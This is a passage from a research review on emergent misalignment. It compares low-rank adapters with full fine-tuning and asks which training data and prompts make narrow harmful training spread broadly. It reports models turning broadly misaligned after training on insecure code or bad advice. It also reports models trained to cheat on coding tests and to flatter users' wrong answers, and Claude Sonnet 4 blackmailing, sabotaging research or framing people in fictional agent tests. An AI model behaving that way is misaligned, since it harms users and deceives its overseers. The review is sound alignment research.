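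Some evidence suggests that these differences matter. Ouyang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, on six language tasks. Rank-8 adapters scored 86.6 on average, and full fine-tuning scored 88.6. When they also updated the original weights with the part of the gradient that the adapters couldn't use, the score rose to 88.7. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) reports a gap in small image classifiers that more rank didn't close. Full fine-tuning had a lower test loss than adapters in every seed, even when the adapters' rank was three times the model's width. An adapter of that rank has about six times as many trainable parameters as the square matrix it modifies, so its disadvantage can't come from a lack of capacity.

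### The contrast on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples with rank-32 adapters and with full fine-tuning. They applied each method to the instruct version, which was already tuned to follow instructions, and to the base version, which had only been pretrained. For each combination, they also trained a control on secure code.

| Method | Starting model | Misaligned answers | Excess over secure-code control, in points (95% interval) |
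|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter | Instruct | 3.41% | 3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Rank-32 adapter | Base | 1.84% | 1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Full fine-tuning | Instruct | 0.34% | 0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Full fine-tuning | Base | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

The contrast held across four seeds, which makes it much more reliable than the single-seed comparison of ranks. It also appears in the base model, so it can't depend on one method damaging earlier alignment training more than the other.

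Full fine-tuning stayed narrow under other settings too. Drake and Eberstadt tried learning rates of $1$, $2$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for one to three epochs, and at most 1.6% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 6.6% for the rank-32 adapter in the comparison of ranks. Counting only prose therefore reduces the gap from tenfold to about fourfold.

Because fully fine-tuned models often answer in code, the paper also checked whether the code was hiding a misaligned persona. When a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was asked to reason before answering, the share of prose answers rose from 26% to 88%, and 2 of 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate of up to about 6%, so this result is weak by itself. Across all four prompt formats tested, 5 of 385 such answers (1.3%) were misaligned, which is more convincing.

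The adapters were trained at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, half the $2 \times 10^{-5}$ used for full fine-tuning. Adapters usually need a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the ratio at about 10, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) puts it at about 33. The adapters' rate therefore looks far too low, but Drake and Eberstadt's rank-stabilized scaling makes up for much of the difference.

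By the earlier estimate, an adapter's output changes on the first step in proportion to the scaling factor times the rank times the learning rate. For Drake and Eberstadt's adapters, this product is $11.3 \times 32 \times 10^{-5} \approx 0.0036$. It would be $32 \times 2 \times 10^{-4} = 0.0064$ under Thinking Machines' rule and about 0.032 under O'Neill and colleagues' recommended settings. The adapters took small steps by either standard, so harder training is unlikely to be why they became more misaligned.

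The grid of learning rates and epochs covered only full fine-tuning, though. He and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with adapters and found them much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. Running the same grid with adapters would show whether some learning rate makes them generalize narrowly too.

### Toward and away from the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt compared the two methods' internal effects by measuring the cosine between activation drift and the persona direction. They measured the drift in the later layers on a fixed set of prompts, and built the persona direction from misaligned and aligned answers by adapter-trained models.

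In one set of runs, the cosines were:

| Method | Starting model | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter | Instruct | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Rank-32 adapter | Base | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Full fine-tuning | Instruct | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | Base | −0.07 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 0.11 means that only about 1% of the drift's squared length lies along the persona direction. In the instruct models, over half lies along the direction from the instruct version back to the base version. The cosine with the opposite direction, from base to instruct, was between −0.75 and −0.80 for both methods and both kinds of code. Fine-tuning undid some of the instruction tuning in every case, but only the adapters trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned. This is good evidence that the misalignment isn't just a return to the base model's behavior.

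Full fine-tuning steers the model away from the misaligned persona about as much on the secure-code controls as on insecure code. Over four seeds of the instruct model, the cosine under full fine-tuning averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code. The difference of −0.008 is smaller than the spread of 0.032 between seeds. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the reversal comes from the method and not from the insecure code.

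The difference between the insecure and secure models measures the effect of the harm in the data. With adapters, the difference is clearly positive. Movement along the persona direction averaged 7.9 units for insecure code and 0.4 for secure code over five seeds of the instruct model. With full fine-tuning, the difference is close to zero. Full fine-tuning therefore seems not to affect the persona, and something about training on code other than the harm seems to move the activations slightly away from it.

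This weakens the best geometric argument against treating full fine-tuning as the high end of the rank scale. Drake and Eberstadt stress that the cosine was positive at every adapter rank and negative under full fine-tuning. Limited capacity can't easily explain a negative value, as the toy model of substitution between directions showed. But it can explain a fall from a positive value toward zero, and the harmful data shows only such a fall once the secure-code control is taken as the baseline.

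The highest rank tested was also only 64, in a model that allows ranks of up to 5,120. The cosine was still falling between ranks 32 and 64, and it could well turn negative at rank 512. Training adapters of rank 512 and above on both kinds of code would test this with less compute than full fine-tuning.

### Concentration in the weights

Activation drift depends on the prompts used to measure it, so Drake and Eberstadt also examined the weight updates. They measured how much of each update projects onto the persona direction and divided this by the amount expected for a random update of the same size. A value of 1 is chance level.

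In the instruct model, adapters scored 3.7 when trained on insecure code and 1.7 when trained on secure code. Full fine-tuning scored 1.4 for insecure code and 1.5 for secure code. The base model showed the same pattern. These figures combine four seeds. The secure-code adapters are an important control because a low-rank update has to concentrate on few directions whatever the training data.

Adapter updates are concentrated along the persona direction only relative to chance. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random update has very little of its size along any one direction, so 3.7 times chance is still well under 1% of the update's squared size. By this measure, adapters use the persona direction more than full fine-tuning does, but most of what they learn lies in other directions.

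### Could full fine-tuning hide an early broad phase?

Full fine-tuning might activate the persona first and suppress it later, so that the model's behavior looks narrow only at the end of training. Such a model could be less safe than it appears, because further training might remove the suppression.

Drake and Eberstadt looked for a hidden persona component in the full update by keeping only its $R$ strongest singular-value pairs and measuring the resulting drift. If the strongest pairs had activated the persona and weaker ones had canceled that effect, the cosine would have been positive at low $R$. It was −0.12 with one pair and −0.08 with either 32 pairs or the whole update. A rank-32 adapter measured on the same prompts had a cosine of 0.14.

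The truncated models' answers were less informative. Misalignment rose slightly at some values of $R$, to at most 1.5%, but it rose just as much in the secure-code control.

Truncation can't reveal everything that happened during training. If the model moved toward the persona early and later moved back along the same direction, the two changes would cancel in the final weights, and no choice of $R$ could separate them. Checkpoints saved during training can show such a detour. Drake and Eberstadt tested eight of them for each kind of code:

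| Training step | Misaligned, insecure code | Misaligned, secure code | Security of code, insecure run | Security of code, secure run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.75% | 0.88% | 77 | 73 |
| 20 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 43 | 51 |
| 37 | 0.25% | 0.00% | 40 | 46 |
| 67 | 0.38% | 0.12% | 42 | 57 |
| 123 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 37 | 41 |
| 224 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 34 | 43 |
| 410 | 0.12% | 0.38% | 28 | 42 |
| Final | 0.12% | 0.00% | 32 | 37 |

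The insecure-code run has no broad phase at any checkpoint. Its highest rate, at step 11, is 6 answers out of 800, and the secure-code run has 7 at the same step. Only 159 of the insecure-code model's answers at that step were code, so a switch to code can't explain the low rate. A brief rise before step 11 or between checkpoints is possible, and there is only one run of each kind. Still, these results are fairly strong evidence against recruitment followed by suppression.

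Drake and Eberstadt go further and say that full fine-tuning built a dedicated mechanism for insecure code from the start. Their evidence for this is weaker. They take the fall in the security score of the model's code, from 77 to 32, as a sign that it was learning the task. But the score of the model trained on *secure* code also fell, from 73 to 37, so most of the fall did not come from learning to write vulnerabilities. From step 20 onward the insecure-code model scored 4 to 15 points lower than this control, so it probably learned some of the intended behavior, but perhaps not much.

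Another possible explanation is that the fully fine-tuned model stayed aligned partly because it learned less about insecure code. However, full fine-tuning moved the activations about twice as far as the rank-32 adapter did, which is evidence against this. Counting vulnerable answers to new coding requests would settle the question.

### Do the two methods usually learn the same thing?

Before anyone compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on emergent misalignment, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared how much each method learns and forgets when a model is trained on programming and mathematics. It used about 100,000 prompt-and-answer pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of unstructured text in another. As *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri et al., 2026) summarizes the results, adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning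 in both settings, and rank 256 caught up only on the prompt-and-answer pairs. Capturing 90% of the variation in full fine-tuning's weight update took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. However, the low-rank adapters preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

Drake and Eberstadt found that, in fine-tuning on insecure code, the method that forgets less spread harmful behavior more. Preserving old abilities does not by itself confine a new behavior, because an adapter can leave most of a model's knowledge intact and still change the character of its answers.

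Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) showed that adapters and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy by changing the weights in different ways. According to Alderete and colleagues, Shuttleworth's team trained adapters of rank 1 to 64 on six classification tasks until their accuracy was close to that of full fine-tuning. The adapters added new singular directions to the weights, nearly orthogonal to those from pretraining, and Shuttleworth's team found that these directions cause forgetting. Full fine-tuning stayed much closer to the original structure. Two models with the same in-domain rate could therefore plausibly differ elsewhere, but we can't predict from this which would be more misaligned.

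Earlier work by Ananya Kumar and colleagues (2022) points more clearly toward Drake and Eberstadt's result. They found that updating all of a model's weights can distort its pretrained features, so that what it learns carries over less well to unfamiliar data than when the features stay frozen. This is a drawback when the model is learning a useful skill, but it would be an advantage if the behavior were harmful. The analogy is loose, though, because an adapter also changes a model's features instead of leaving them frozen.

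More recent studies find that the gap in learning is often small when training is well tuned. Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and searched for the best learning rate for each. On typical fine-tuning datasets, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss throughout training. This held only when the adapters covered all the layers, especially the large feed-forward ones, and could store the information in the dataset. Low-rank adapters followed the same loss curve at first and then learned more slowly.

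Their way of estimating capacity suggests that a rank-one adapter is large enough to learn insecure code. They cite a figure of about 2 bits of storage per trainable weight and estimate that a dataset contains at most about 1 bit per token. Rank-one adapters throughout Qwen2.5-32B have about 8.4 million weights, enough for about 17 million bits. The 6,000 answers would have to average about 2,800 tokens each to exceed that, and a short Python program is far shorter. Cundy did find that lower ranks learned the code less well, but slower learning is a more likely cause than a lack of storage.

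Thinking Machines also found that, on some data, large batch sizes hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and the gap was about the same at every rank. They attribute this gap to the training dynamics of a product of two matrices. Similar dynamics could affect how broadly a behavior generalizes, but Thinking Machines measured only loss and task performance.

O'Neill and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for full fine-tuning. Its loss was at or below that of rank-64 adapters in all 72 matched comparisons, across nine models and four commercial datasets. The adapters still achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the original model.

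Differences between full fine-tuning and adapters can come from how the learning rates were chosen. Alderete and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models to recognize unsafe prompts, and full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than adapters at conventional learning rates. When they chose both learning rates by the same search, the two methods became equivalent on the one architecture they checked. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best learning rate also depends on how the adapter is initialized and scaled. Under one initialization and scaling, the best rate was the same across ranks and often close to the best rate for full fine-tuning.

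These studies don't show whether a harmful behavior would spread equally far under full fine-tuning and adapter training, since two models can have the same loss on insecure code and still answer questions about their wishes differently. The studies are more useful for designing a fair comparison, because they show that well-tuned adapters can usually come close to full fine-tuning on the task itself.

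For bad medical advice, Mukherjee and colleagues found about the same generalization slopes with full fine-tuning as with adapters. Whether the two methods differ in how broadly a trained behavior generalizes therefore probably depends on the data.

### The GPT-4o counterexample

Full fine-tuning on insecure code can have broad effects. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on such code. Drake and Eberstadt describe this training as full fine-tuning, the same method that had almost no broad effect on Qwen2.5-32B with the same kind of data.

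Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, report similar results from OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which they also describe as changing all the weights. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 67.7 for alignment after training on insecure code and 95.7 after training on secure code. For GPT-4.1, the scores were 41.9 and 93.6. Outside researchers can't inspect the weights, so the service's method is difficult to confirm.

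They also trained two large Qwen models with rank-32 adapters. The gaps between models trained on secure and insecure code were 21 and 30 points, compared with 28 for GPT-4o and 52 for GPT-4.1. The Qwen models became much less coherent even after training on secure code, so we can't use these gaps to rank the two methods. But the results don't suggest that full fine-tuning protected the GPT models.

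Drake and Eberstadt argue that insecure code lies closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o's representations than in Qwen2.5-32B's, so extra capacity doesn't keep the behavior narrow in GPT-4o. They note that training on code still affected GPT-4o less than training on advice. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful and correct answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was harmful, but code required 75%.

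Drake and Eberstadt offer this explanation only as an untested hypothesis, because they can't measure distances inside GPT-4o. It also risks being circular. If the only evidence that code is close to misalignment in a model is that full fine-tuning misaligned that model, the explanation could fit any result. The mixing experiment doesn't solve this, because it compares two datasets within GPT-4o, not GPT-4o with Qwen. The two models also differ in size, pretraining and earlier alignment training, and any of these might be responsible.

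OpenAI could test the hypothesis by training GPT-4o on insecure code with adapters of several ranks. If the code is close to general misalignment in that model, low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning should spread the behavior about equally at the same in-domain rate. If low-rank adapters spread it much more than full fine-tuning, capacity would matter in GPT-4o too, and closeness alone couldn't explain why the behavior spread under full fine-tuning.

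## Why do the same settings spread one kind of training data and confine another?

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that some data lies closer to general misalignment than other data, based on a comparison of four harmful datasets. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked each model the usual eight general questions. They also had 200 training answers from each dataset rated for how openly harmful they were.

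| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Each rate averages one run from the base model and one from the instruct model. The rate for insecure code corresponds to one misaligned answer out of 1,600.

Training data rated as more openly harmful doesn't consistently produce a more broadly harmful model. Among the three advice datasets, the misalignment rate falls as explicitness rises, and across all four datasets the rank correlation is only 0.2. Insecure code and medical advice are less than 10 points apart on explicitness, although their misalignment rates are at opposite ends of the table.

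The comparison doesn't include in-domain rates for the advice datasets. Perhaps the model learned to give reckless sports advice less thoroughly than bad medical advice. If so, part of the gap between 6.4% and 21.7% reflects the amount learned. Such a difference is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between medical advice and code, but it could well explain the order of the three advice datasets.

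### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt explain these results with two variables: the distance between a task and the model's broad misaligned direction, and the capacity of the training method. They assume the direction exists before fine-tuning. In their account, if a dataset's natural solution lies near that direction, a model that fits the data becomes broadly misaligned under any method. If the solution lies far away, the model can fit the data with a dedicated mechanism, but only if the method has enough capacity to build one. A low-rank adapter lacks that capacity, so it relies on the misaligned direction instead.

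This gives four cases:

| | Low-rank adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (far) | Spreads (3.4%) | Stays narrow (0.3%) |
| Bad medical advice (near) | Should spread (not measured) | Spreads (about 22%) |

The premise about the direction has good support. In the base model, before any instruction tuning, a classifier based on the persona direction separated misaligned from aligned responses with an AUC of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

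The evidence on distance is much weaker. When Drake and Eberstadt measured it geometrically, the 95% interval for the contrast between medical advice and code ran from 0.0002 to 0.036, which barely excludes zero. They could not measure it this way for financial or sports advice, because those datasets lack the matched harmless answers required. They therefore treat distance as an intuition and rely on a different test for evidence.

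Speaking of a single broad direction is also a simplification. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a separate persona direction for each dataset and compared them after whitening, a rescaling that keeps directions in which activations generally vary a lot from dominating the comparison. The cosine was 0.27 between code and medical advice but only 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs, while two runs on the same insecure code gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. A dataset can therefore be near one kind of broad misalignment and far from another. The "far" dataset's direction overlaps most with that of the most potent "near" dataset, which fits the account a little awkwardly, although overlap between the resulting personas is different from the distance between a task and a persona.

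### The loss-slope probe

If a model relies on the persona because it helps with the training task, then pushing the model toward the persona should lower the training loss. Drake and Eberstadt tested this directly. They ran the model on training examples, added a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the persona direction $\hat v$ to its activations $h$, and measured how fast the loss changed:

$$s = \left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,L(h+\varepsilon \hat v)\right|_{\varepsilon=0}.$$

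A negative slope means a small push toward the persona makes the training answers more probable. In the instruct model before fine-tuning, the slope was $-0.52$ for insecure code and $-0.37$ for secure code. A push of the same length in a random direction gave a slope of about zero.

So the persona direction does offer a shortcut on insecure code at the start of training. But the slope for secure code is 71% as steep, and adapters trained on secure code barely moved toward the persona. Most of the initial slope therefore can't be what makes a model misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt built the direction from models trained on insecure code, so it may partly reflect code in general. The difference of 0.15 between the two slopes is probably what matters, and it comes from a single run of the probe.

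After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope had fallen to about $-0.004$, and steering in either direction changed the loss by at most 0.01. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the model had learned another way to do the task and no longer relied on the persona. For the other three datasets, the size of the slope after training was 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for financial and 0.150 for medical advice, and their misalignment rates rank in the same order.

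Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Without insecure code, the obvious outlier, the remaining three would match by chance one time in six. Those three also match the explicitness ratings perfectly, but in reverse order. Drake and Eberstadt call the result tentative.

The slopes after training are not much use for forecasting either, because a developer must train the model to measure them and could then just ask it the eight questions. A slope measured in the original model would be much more useful, but this is reported only for the two code datasets.

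A well-trained model can also depend heavily on the persona and still have a slope near zero. Suppose the loss depends on the amount $p$ of persona in the activations as $\tfrac{1}{2}k(p-p^*)^2$. The slope is then zero at $p=p^*$, however large $p^*$ is and however badly the model would do without the persona. The steering test addresses this possibility for insecure code, because larger pushes in both directions had little effect. But it may explain why the 7-billion-parameter model had a slope of only 0.013 after full fine-tuning on medical advice, even though it was misaligned about 24% of the time.

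Drake and Eberstadt explain the 7-billion-parameter result by saying that medical advice can produce misalignment directly, without using the persona as a shortcut. That may be true, but at 32 billion parameters they treat a large slope on the same data as a sign that a dataset will spread. If spreading is compatible with both large and small slopes, the probe can't test their explanation. This is only a reason for caution, because models of different sizes have activations with different dimensions, so their slopes aren't strictly comparable.

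### Medical advice with adapters

Other groups have come close to filling the unmeasured cell, medical advice with a low-rank adapter.

The best evidence comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-14B on medical advice at eight ranks and with full fine-tuning and got similar generalization slopes throughout. In another case, Askin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B adapters on harmful medical advice and tested them on a mix of advice and critique prompts about medicine and sports. Misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 83.5%. A quarter of the test prompts asked for medical advice, but even if the model failed on all of those, the rate on the rest would be 78%. The judge also counted untruthful and unhelpful answers against alignment, so these rates aren't comparable with those from the eight general questions.

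The evidence is less direct at 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used adapters on Qwen2.5-32B itself and found that training on risky financial advice produced broad misalignment. In Drake and Eberstadt's account, that data also lies near the broad direction. Drake and Eberstadt report that Edward Turner and colleagues also used a low-rank adapter to produce their misaligned 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained on one of the Turner group's sets of harmful text.

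The prediction is therefore almost certainly right, but it is a weak test of the account because nearly every explanation of emergent misalignment implies that adapters will generalize broadly from bad medical advice. The rank comparison already proposed for Qwen2.5-32B would be a stronger test, since the account implies that changing the rank should change how broadly the model generalizes from code but not from medical advice.

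Insecure code, the other adapter case, produces misalignment less reliably than the distance and capacity account implies. Domingues and colleagues trained eight newer open-weight models on 13 datasets with the same adapter rank, scaling and learning rate as Drake and Eberstadt. On the original eight questions, the average misalignment rate was 0.00 after insecure code and 0.18 after incorrect financial advice. Under the account, a far dataset and a rank-32 adapter should have produced at least some misalignment. Prompt format may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Drake and Eberstadt mostly trained on plain text, and the rate for insecure code fell from 4.8% to 2.1% when they used the model's own chat format. But the further fall to zero suggests that the shortcut through the persona exists in only some models.

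Drake and Eberstadt's own results with Google's Gemma-2-27B support the same conclusion. After training on insecure code, the model wrote vulnerable code about 21% of the time, twice as often as its control, so it had learned the task. Its rate of broad misalignment was 1.7%, against 0.5% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.055$).

A model that scores zero on the eight questions can still have changed broadly in other respects. In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, training on insecure code produced, on average, 18% of the largest possible increase in each model's discrimination. Training on misaligned answers to mathematics problems, which also scored 0.00 on the eight questions, produced 31% of the largest possible increase in deception. Scores on the eight questions explain only 28% of the variation in deception between fine-tuned models. Some datasets whose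 effects seem confined may therefore be changing behaviors that most studies don't measure.

### Task and topic

"Distance" might simply mean how much the training task differs from answering the eight general questions, rather than position relative to a persona. Those questions need prose answers, and several are requests for advice. Giving medical, financial or sports advice is closer to that task than writing Python functions is.

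Askin and colleagues found that misalignment follows the task more than the topic, which supports this reading. They trained a separate adapter for each combination of topic and task, using harmful responses to 4,100 prompts. In Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user directly what to do. It transferred much less from critique to tutoring, even on the same topic.

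Natural tasks differ in many ways at once, so Askin and colleagues repeated the test with artificial tasks. They trained a small model (the size of the smallest GPT-2) from scratch on sequences of abstract "steps". The topic determined which steps could follow each other, and the task determined which steps the model had to repeat as its answer. Each task had two valid answers, such as the last step in the sequence or the first. They labeled one "aligned" and trained the model to prefer it in every combination of topic and task, then trained it to give the other answer in one of those combinations.

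The labels are arbitrary, so the spread of the switch doesn't depend on harm or on a persona. The switch spread further to similar tasks than to similar topics. The model often gave the "misaligned" answer on quite different topics when the task stayed the same, but transfer fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar topics.

In a second artificial world, with six tasks, the switch spread further across topics for tasks that the model had learned well. Tasks with low accuracy might just be harder to change, so Askin and colleagues also divided the spread by the size of the change on the training topic. The relationship weakened but remained. They suggest that a model performs a well-learned task with the same internal computation on every topic, so editing it for one topic edits it for all. With a poorly learned task, the model may treat each topic separately. Six data points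 can't establish this explanation, but it would be worth testing in real models. If it is right, a narrow change should spread further within a task in better models.

These findings explain why behaviors learned from insecure code and medical advice spread differently, without appealing to capacity. Models are good at both coding and giving advice, so each behavior should spread widely within its own task, but the usual test measures only advice. A model that learns to sabotage code might do so in every kind of code and still answer questions about marriage normally.

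But task similarity can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't explain why behavior learned from insecure code spread in Qwen2.5-32B with a low-rank adapter but not with full fine-tuning, or why medical advice produces more than three times as much misalignment as sports advice when the task is the same. The difference may depend partly on how easily the advice suggests a general attitude. Someone who recommends a dangerous climb could be a thrill-seeker who means well, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason for telling a patient to ignore serious symptoms. This is speculation, and raters could test it by judging what each answer implies about its author instead of how harmful it looks.

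Askin and colleagues also separated the effect of the training text from the effect of the behavior it teaches. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every next token, so the teacher can supervise the student on text that another model wrote. Their teachers were two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on medical tutoring and one on summaries of sports text. The breadth of the change in the student depended almost entirely on the teacher. Students of the medical tutor gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when trained on the tutor's text and 51.7% when trained on the sports model's text. For students of the sports model, the rates were 12.8% on the tutor's text and 16.4% on the sports model's own text.

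The choice of prompts still affected how much of the teacher's behavior the students learned. With misaligned teachers based on Llama-3.1-8B, students trained using varied everyday prompts gave misaligned answers 71.5% of the time. The rate was 31.8% for students trained using mathematics problems, even though they saw more than six times as many examples. The mathematics students may have learned less of the same behavior rather than a narrower version of it.

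### Distance from the default persona

A behavior fine-tuned under one system prompt can also spread to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona, which it shows without special instructions and which still influences its answers when a system prompt assigns it another role. Training under a prompt close to the default should change this shared persona and therefore spread to other prompts, while training under a prompt that calls up a very different character should affect only that character. Researchers can test this by measuring how far the prompt is from the default before training and checking whether that distance predicts how much the behavior spreads.

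They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with the user's wrong answers, and cheating on coding tests. For each behavior they used 15 different system prompts, one per run, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They then tested every model under its own prompt and under the others. The measure of narrowness is

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \overline{B}_{\text{other}},$$

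where $B_{\text{train}}$ is the rate of the behavior under the training prompt and $\overline{B}_{\text{other}}$ is its average rate under the other prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behavior.

Zhao and colleagues ran the original model on 10,000 passages of web text under each system prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. A prompt's distance from the default is one minus the cosine similarity between its average and the average with no system prompt, averaged over a range of layers. Prompts farther from the default gave narrower behavior, with a mean correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" spread goblins almost everywhere. The paper's abstract says narrowness correlates with similarity, which reverses the finding.

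A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness, and 0.59 for about a third. That is impressive for a measurement made before training, especially since Drake and Eberstadt got no clear result from their own distance measure. The correlation varies in strength between behaviors, though, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank prompts, not to predict how far a behavior will spread.

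They also changed the distance deliberately. They first trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 ordinary web passages to give the same answers under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. This cut the prompt's distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then trained the model to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, the narrowness was $-0.1$ points, compared with 18.5 without the first stage. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behavior they tried.

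The effect on goblins was much smaller, a drop from 61.9 to 51.3 points. A control also shows that distance isn't the only factor. When the first stage trained two unrelated prompts to resemble each other, the mentor prompt's distance hardly changed, yet the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 16.9 and that of cheating rose to 26.0. Any extra training can therefore change narrowness by eight or nine points, but the drop to $-0.1$ is too large to explain that way.

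It is less clear that these results require a persona. The first stage in effect teaches the model to ignore the mentor prompt, and a model can't confine a behavior to a prompt that it ignores. The earlier gating toy gives the same pattern with no characters in it. Its leak from one context to others, for a shared part $c$ and a context-specific part $m$, is

$$\frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2+|m|^2}.$$

With $|c|=3$, lengthening $m$ from 1 to 3 reduces the leak from 0.9 to 0.5. A distinctive system prompt acts like a long $m$. On this view, the default persona matters because prompts that resemble it have nothing distinctive for training to use. Testing prompts that are far from the default but close to many of the other test prompts could separate the two explanations. The toy model implies that behavior trained under them would spread to those neighbors, whereas the persona hierarchy implies that it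 would stay narrow.

Zhao and colleagues' result covers system prompts, not subjects. Medical advice datasets usually have no system prompt or a generic one, so training on them happens at or near the default prompt. This may be one reason why bad advice spreads so easily under ordinary settings. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to contexts that the conversation only implies, such as a medical question.

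### Training good behavior

The kind of data also matters when developers want a behavior to spread, as they often do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model works as an agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such opportunities 22% of the time.

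The first training dataset closely resembled the test. Its roughly 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens, showed the assistant declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas, but training on them lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Training on new responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its values before declining lowered the rate to about 3%. The scenarios and final choices were much the same in both datasets, so the improvement came from the added reasoning.

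A third dataset was much less like the test: a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Three million tokens of this data did as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like data with explanations. The model trained on it also did best on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behavior. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step where Claude rewrote each response to better fit the principles, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as without the training.

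This result conflicts only at first sight with Askin and colleagues' finding that behavior transfers best to the same task, because the two studies compare different things. Askin and colleagues held the kind of harmful response fixed and varied the task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on advice given in a chat transferred better to an agent with access to email than demonstrations of the agent's task did, but the responses also changed, from plain refusals to explained ones.

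One explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that training on a response generalizes more broadly when the response reveals more about the character giving it. Many characters would decline to blackmail someone, including one who never noticed the opportunity, but far fewer would explain why blackmail is wrong. A response that explains this is therefore stronger evidence of a generally ethical character.

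Askin and colleagues found that good behavior can generalize very widely in a misaligned model. Training on sound data from almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. They suggest that realigning a model is easier than misaligning it because safety training had already taught these models to behave well, so the sound data only has to restore that behavior. The same could be true of Claude, which also had safety training on chat conversations before these experiments.

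*Teaching Claude Why* doesn't isolate the role of the data as cleanly as a study of training settings would. Kutasov and colleagues don't report learning rates or say whether they used adapters, and the datasets differed in length and writing quality as well as content. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 examples gave similar results, which makes length a less likely explanation. The tests also cover only a few fictional situations. Still, the fall from 15% to 3% on nearly the same scenarios is probably larger than any effect of the differences in generalization slope that Mukherjee and colleagues found between adapter ranks.

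How far a behavior spreads may also depend on the model's earlier training, because models with different backgrounds can learn different things from the same examples. In the artificial world of Askin and colleagues, training on the hardest task spread the "misaligned" answer to other topics about 7% of the time when such answers made up a third of the pretraining data, and 15% when they made up all of it. For the easiest task, the pretraining mix hardly mattered. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents that discussed the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models trained on documents about different principles could have different values after identical fine-tuning.

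## Does it matter which layers and modules are trained?

The choice of layers to train can change how broadly a behavior generalizes, even between models that have learned it equally well. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, each working on the output of the layers before it. Training the early layers therefore changes the input to all the later ones, while training only the last few doesn't affect how the earlier layers process a prompt. The two main modules in each layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

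### Surgical fine-tuning

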